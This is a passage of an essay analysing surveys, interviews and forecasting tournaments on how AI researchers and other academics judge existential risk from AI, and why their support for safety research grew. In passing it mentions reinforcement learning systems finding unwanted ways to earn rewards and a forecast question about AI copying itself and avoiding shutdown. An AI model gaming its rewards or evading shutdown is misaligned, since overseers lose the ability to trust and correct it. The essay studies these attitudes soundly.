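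Grace and colleagues don't give the sizes of these groups, and some are probably small. When they compared forecast dates by time in the field, they had data on only 208 people. If 40 people in the table had at least 20 years' experience, the standard error of their 48% figure would be about 8 percentage points, and the 10-point gap between them and the full sample could be due to chance.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses the 2022 AI Impacts data, found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from advanced AI and were more sympathetic to alignment research. The 2023 figures for time in the field show a difference in the same direction. The apparent conflict with the conclusion that seniority matters little comes mostly from how the two analyses describe a small gap. The analysis of the 2022 data is also less precise, because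 only 149 people answered that survey's general question about extinction.

A poll of professors alone also suggests they resemble the rest of the field. In a 2023 Generation Lab survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

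Gates's interviews are even weak evidence for the opposite of what Hobbhahn saw. The interviewees who accepted both the alignment argument and the argument from instrumental convergence had a higher average h-index (the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each) and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was 0.37 among 67 people (p = 0.002). However, Gates's team calculated more than 350 correlations between people's backgrounds and their answers, so one this strong would not be surprising even if none of the links were real.

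Hobbhahn could still be right about how professors behave in conversation. Anna Weber, the invented professor, might answer 5% on a questionnaire and then cut off a student who brings up the subject at a poster session. Professors can also ignore a survey more easily than a person. Highly cited authors were less likely than others to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and the dismissive ones may have been the least likely.

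### Why professors might be more dismissive

Hobbhahn offers three explanations. Professors owe most of their status to their current research, so they have a strong reason to continue it. Hobbhahn was a PhD student with much less experience and power than the professors he spoke to. The professors had also worked with AI for years and had seen waves of excitement fade and systems perform much worse than promised.

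The data don't support one implication of the explanation about past hype, that experienced researchers should expect advanced AI later than others do. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on forecast dates. Among 78 of Gates's interviewees, those who had started their PhDs longer ago were slightly more likely to say that advanced AI would one day exist.

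Expectations about AI may matter more than career stage. A reader asked Hobbhahn which senior academics had taken him seriously. He said this seemed to depend strongly on whether they thought AI would transform the world soon or was just another wave of hype, but added that his sample was too small to generalise from. Gates similarly found that everyone interested in working on alignment expected advanced AI to arrive eventually.

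A professor whose status depends on a topic has a reason to keep working on it, but loses nothing by saying in an anonymous survey that catastrophe is possible. The first explanation could therefore be true even though senior researchers give similar probabilities. It also suggests that older researchers should be less willing to switch to alignment. Gates's data show no clear pattern by age, but only 55 interviewees answered that question and few were professors.

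Nobody seems to have tested the explanation about Hobbhahn's standing. Testing it would mean having a student and a professor present the same argument to similar audiences. Krueger's experience fits the explanation, because senior colleagues came to him with their worries once he was a professor, but AI had also become far more capable by then.

### Vision, language and reinforcement learning

Gates's team also compared research areas, using the interests people listed on Google Scholar and their own websites. Many people had several interests, so they appear in more than one row below. The last column gives the number who responded to the instrumental convergence argument. The number who responded to the alignment argument was slightly different.

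| Research area | Never called the alignment argument valid | Never called instrumental convergence valid | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 58% | 45% | 11 |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% | 16 |
| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 |
| Near-term safety and related topics | 18% | 29% | 17 |

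Vision and language researchers rejected the alignment argument about twice as often as those in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning researchers often see a system find an unwanted way to earn rewards, whereas a program that labels photographs doesn't appear to pursue anything. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety, and less likely than others to think that advanced AI would ever exist.

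The groups are too small to establish these differences. With about 20 people in each, a gap as large as the one between vision and reinforcement learning would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The team compared 12 areas, or 66 pairs, so chance alone should produce a few gaps that large.

The results also depend on how the team sorted people. Of the deep-learning researchers identified by the interests they listed online, 35% never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 55% of those identified by what they told Gates about their work, though the second group had only about ten people. The roboticists, of whom there were only eight, were fairly open to the alignment argument but rejected instrumental convergence more often than any other group in the table.

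None of the dozen or so language researchers whom Gates interviewed in early 2022, months before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, said that advanced AI would arrive within 50 years. About a fifth of all the interviewees did. If language researchers were as likely as that to say so, there would be about a 7% probability that none in a group of 12 would. Most of the several hundred language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed a few months later saw recent work as a significant step towards AGI, so those whom Gates interviewed may have been unusually sceptical.

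General impressions of a discipline aren't reliable either, even from its own members. Michael and colleagues found that language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that scale alone would solve most of the field's problems.

The most believable difference is that people who already worked on near-term safety and related topics, such as robustness, privacy and fairness, were more likely to accept the alignment argument. They study how AI systems fail, so another way they could fail may not seem strange to them. This complicates the idea of two hostile camps, one worried about present harms and the other about future ones. But the group had only 17 people and combined several topics, so the result can't show what specialists in AI ethics think.

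### Sector and gender

In 2023, university and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in the 2022 data, academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, and people in industry about humans being unable to control AI.

It is hard to see why the two groups would differ in opposite directions on such similar questions. Only 149 people answered one question and 162 the other, and these samples were then split by sector. The charts' error bars show one standard error, which is a weak standard. If the bars of two equally large groups just fail to overlap, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 16% of the time.

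O'Donovan and colleagues had far more respondents and found modest differences between industry and universities in what people worried about. In industry, 7% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% in universities, and 9% named jobs, compared with 7%. People in industry were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Some may feel defensive about their products, though they may also know more about how companies test them.

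There is less evidence about gender, because so few women work in AI. Gates interviewed only eight women. Women made up around a tenth of the researchers whose details Grace and colleagues checked, and they were less likely than men to respond. The women who did respond generally gave less weight than men to extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. They don't report a gender difference for existential risk, but the survey could easily have missed one. Women made up 18% of respondents, and only about 23 of them would have named that risk if women did so as often as men.

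### Asia, North America and China

The most consistent regional difference is in when researchers expect advanced AI to arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, the Asian group expected it 11 years earlier than all the others combined. These groups are large, with 624 people from Asia, 499 from Europe and 414 from North America.

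The evidence on danger is less clear. In 2023, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. A small difference between regions in the share giving at least 10% could be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. On the question about five long-run outcomes, the Asian and North American groups both gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 15% in the Asian group and 10% in the North American group.

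*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found the opposite in the 2022 data, where people who had studied in North America gave bad outcomes significantly higher probabilities than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. The 2023 sample was much larger and should be given more weight, but a regional difference that reverses within a year is probably small, if it exists at all.

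None of this shows what researchers in China think, because many people leave the country where they took their first degree. Eleven of Gates's 97 interviewees had studied in China as undergraduates, but only four of the 97 worked there.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 300 people who work in China, 8% of those who named a country. They don't report this group's worries separately, and they ran the survey only in English, which may have excluded researchers with less contact with the West. Even a separate figure would be imprecise, because only about ten respondents in China would have named existential risk if they did so as often as everyone else.

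Some prominent Chinese academics have publicly warned of extreme risks from AI. Grace and colleagues cite *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, including three from Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao (a Turing Award winner), Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue. Their participation shows that a Chinese professor can hold this view openly, but three eminent academics at one university don't indicate how many others share it.

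### Academics outside AI

Philosophers have a reputation for taking existential risk more seriously than engineers do. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises Müller and Bostrom's poll as showing that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields were more worried than technical researchers. But the poll can't support a conclusion about philosophers in general, because the more worried groups came from specialist conferences, and philosophers who attend those probably have different views from philosophers who work on unrelated subjects.

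A 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and others allows a slightly fairer comparison between specialists. Grace and colleagues give the median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
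| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

There were only 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts in total, and not all of them were academics. Their intervals overlap so much that the nuclear and biological experts may have been just as worried as the AI experts. The 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were clearly less worried, with a median about an eighth of the AI experts'. Knowledge of AI therefore doesn't seem to explain who was worried here. People who study catastrophes for a living may see them more readily, or may have chosen the work because they were already concerned.

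There is less evidence about economists and mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes economists, but the median for all experts combined is little guide to what economists think. Gates's "mathematics or theory" group consisted of people who submit papers to AI conferences, so its responses can't be taken as the views of mathematicians in general.

There is one first-hand account of how behavioural and biological scientists responded, from the academic who had talked to 30 to 50 faculty members and commented on Hobbhahn's advice. The idea of aligning AI with human values excited some of the brightest of these scientists, because many of them study those values. They then asked whether AI safety researchers would respect their expertise and want to work with them. The academic had to answer "probably not", because the field expected newcomers to know machine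 learning.

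## What drove the change

Between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s, AI improved, advocates refined their arguments, well-known researchers joined them, and many newcomers entered the field. Any of these changes could have made academics take the risk more seriously, but they overlapped so much that their effects are hard to separate.

Hobbhahn suggested three causes in 2022: more rigorous explanations in academics' own language, advocates with academic standing, and more capable AI. Krueger mostly credits language models, which he thinks made alignment useful and so brought about a change that years of argument had not. Hobbhahn and Arkose both found that academics also cared about publishing and funding, so papers, conferences and grants may have helped. Bengio has pointed to misbehaviour observed in real systems. The average view could also have changed without anyone changing their mind,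 as new researchers joined the field and older ones left.

### What the timing rules out

In the AI Impacts survey, support for more safety research rose mostly before researchers began to expect advanced AI much sooner, which suggests that earlier forecasts did not cause most of the rise. Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, support rose by 19 percentage points, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year. Over the next fourteen months, the date came 13 years closer, but support rose by only two points.

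Grace and colleagues closed the 2022 survey on 3 August, before ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and AAAI's safety track, so none of these can explain the first rise.

The test is weaker for the second period. The number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences doubled between 2022 and 2023, so someone who answered "more" both times may have wanted a larger total in 2023. The two-point rise also has a margin of error of about six points, so the true rise could have been as large as eight points, but not as large as the earlier 19-point rise.

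AI Impacts ran no survey between 2016 and 2022, so its figures can't separate the effects of events within that period, such as the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, so there is no rise to explain. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences was about 1% in 2022 and reached 8.3% in 2026, so events that came too late to explain the rise in support could still have changed what researchers worked on.

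### Four months of argument

The best evidence on how far argument alone can change people's views comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They forecast various threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

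The discussion should have brought the participants closer together if they had weighed the evidence methodically. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when nobody can soon prove a forecast wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much risk others saw.

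The tournament did not test typical academics. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the worried participants probably already knew the arguments. The discussion also covered 59 questions, which left limited time for AI.

A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt only with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried experts came through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

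The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

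Part of even this small movement came from events rather than arguments. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Concern about AI can therefore make people more optimistic if they expect others to act on it. This might be one reason AI researchers' estimates did not rise in 2023, though no survey has tested this.

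Both projects show how hard it is to change the probability estimates of people who already have a position. They provide less evidence about how academics respond when they first hear the argument, or whether a better explanation makes the subject seem worth studying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared early enough to have contributed to the rise in support, but Field's randomised test of written arguments was too small to show how much effect a good explanation can have.

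### Dangers that people can picture

Hobbhahn thought AI had become capable enough for people to imagine problems that AI safety researchers had been describing for a decade. A reader of Hobbhahn's post thought the biggest obstacle for most academics was the belief that advanced AI was far off, but that recent progress had impressed them and made them more open.

The surveys give little evidence that researchers were more impressed by the speed of progress in 2022 than in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 predicted later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks included in both surveys. The share who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022.

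But a danger can become easier to picture without seeming closer. A researcher might have expected high-level machine intelligence around 2060 in both survey years, but by 2022 have used a program that wrote fluent text in ways nobody could fully explain. Hobbhahn's claim is about how easily people can picture the danger, which the surveys did not measure.

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily make people think catastrophe is more likely. In the follow-up to the tournament, both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts. But the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Progress in many AI capabilities would therefore not change either group's risk estimates much.

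The tournament's first results suggest the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks. The short-term forecasts covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, so they are a poor test of who understood AI best.

The evidence is stronger for Hinton and Bengio, who became much more worried once advanced AI seemed close. They also began to campaign, which is a much larger change than answering "more" to a question about research priorities. Expecting advanced AI soon may be more likely to make a worried person act than to make an indifferent person approve of safety research.

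### The influence of colleagues

In the follow-up to the tournament, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people may defer to those they respect, or may assume that respected people would change their minds only if they had learned something important. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely.

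If AI researchers reacted in the same way, Hinton and Bengio's statements in May 2023 should have had a large effect. By October, researchers' support for safety research had hardly changed, and their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe had not changed. Perhaps researchers don't defer much to famous colleagues, and Cho thinks they shouldn't. Or the statements may have made people more willing to voice concerns they already had, which wouldn't show up in an anonymous survey.

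In 2022, Hobbhahn told his listeners about four less famous academics, Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Bowman and Krueger, who worked in machine learning and showed that a career in safety research was possible. He found that mentioning them made people a little less afraid for their own careers.

Hobbhahn also argued that professors matter even if they never work on AI safety, because they teach students, review papers and help decide who gets funding. One sympathetic professor on a hiring committee can make the subject a safer career choice for several students, though a survey of attitudes would count only the professor's change of view.

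### Alignment became useful

Krueger was surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the sort of new and fundamental problems that scientists usually love. In his view, the field was drawn in by the commercial value of making language models do what their users wanted, not by curiosity or fear of extinction.

This explains why so few safety papers focus mainly on catastrophic dangers, and why the number of safety papers grew even though there was no sign, at least up to 2023, that researchers thought extinction more likely.

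Krueger's dates fit less well, because he says interest surged from 2020, but safety's share of conference papers rose sharply only after 2022. Researchers need time to write papers and get them accepted, so Krueger may have noticed students' interest before it led to publications. Still, the largest increase came after ChatGPT had shown how valuable a model that follows instructions could be.

Conferences and funders mostly followed this interest, although a few donors had begun to pay for safety research in 2015. AAAI's track and the American government's grant programme both started in 2023, when most researchers already supported more safety research, so they are a poor explanation for the change in opinion, though a better one for the later change in what researchers worked on. In 2022, some of Gates's interviewees were open to working on alignment but wanted a more specific question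 or better incentives. By 2025, such researchers could build on hundreds of recent papers and submit their work to a dedicated track at a major conference.

Growth in research on AI risk can sustain itself. Each accepted paper makes the next one easier to publish by giving later authors something to cite and adding to the pool of qualified reviewers. The initial interest prompted by language models could therefore have had a lasting effect, even on researchers who never worried about losing control of AI.

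### Newcomers instead of converts

Cohort replacement could in principle explain the whole rise in support for safety research, without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose two-thirds of the authors surveyed in 2022 had entered the field since 2016, and the remaining third still supported more safety research at the old rate of 49%. The overall share would reach 68% if about 78% of the newcomers supported it, since ⅓ × 49% + ⅔ × 78% is about 68%.

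The two-thirds is a hypothetical figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If n is the share of newcomers, the share of them who would have to support more safety research is 49% + 19%/n:

| Newcomers among the 2022 authors | Support needed among newcomers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73% |
| Two-thirds | 78% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 40% | 97% |

If newcomers made up less than about 37%, even unanimous support among them would not be enough.

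There were probably enough newcomers. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey had worked in their area of AI for five years, so more than half of the 2022 respondents may have entered that area after the 2016 survey. Some of them had probably moved from another area of AI, but the field was also growing fast. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 85% more papers in 2022 than in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, at least 46% of the 2022 authors were new since 2019.

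It is less likely that newcomers differed enough from established researchers to explain the change. If two-thirds of researchers were newcomers, support for safety research would have to be more than 28 points higher among them than among established researchers. Grace and colleagues don't report this support by experience. But in 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was only about seven points higher among those with less than five years in their area than among the rest.

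If the gap in support for safety research was also seven points, newcomers would account for about five points of the 19-point rise. Support among people who had been in the field since 2016 would have had to rise from 49% to about 63%, so most of the change would have come from people changing their minds. This is a rough estimate, because it takes the gap from a question about probability, whose median answer never changed. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, which could be used to improve the estimate.

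Even a change that came entirely from newcomers would need a cause. Students might have entered the field with different views because they had grown up with better AI, read clearer explanations, or had a professor who took the subject seriously. Cohort replacement would show only that these influences affected people who were still forming their opinions.

### Misbehaving systems and the reasons academics give now

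Several sceptics, including some of Gates's interviewees, had said in advance that real examples would change their views. In the follow-up to the tournament, sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would revise their estimates if AI showed dangerous abilities. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down.

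They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert only slightly, on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who initially puts the risk at 1%. A demonstration would raise this person's estimate to about 3.4%, still far below the worried experts' estimates, and its absence would lower it to about 0.4%.

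Many of the incidents that academics now cite happened after the last published AI Impacts survey, so nobody can yet say how much they have changed opinion in the field. The Hugging Face break-in led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise parts of their view, but not its core. Bengio was already worried before he began to cite such incidents.

Others cite what AI can do in their own subject. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its president the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it could mean for humanity. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that they wanted the society to declare an emergency.

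The Oxford mathematician Ben Green explained the signatories' reasoning in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a post on the blog of Terence Tao, another leading mathematician. Green wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but that mathematicians can see the speed of development for themselves. The signatories said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

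Mathematicians had good reason to be surprised when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, in July 2025. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

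This is the clearest recent case of academics outside AI citing its capabilities as their reason for concern, and it counters the suspicion that they are repeating a company's marketing. But 42 signatures don't show how many mathematicians agree, or when the signatories began to worry. AI's performance in mathematics is also better evidence of how quickly it is improving than of whether people will be able to control it.
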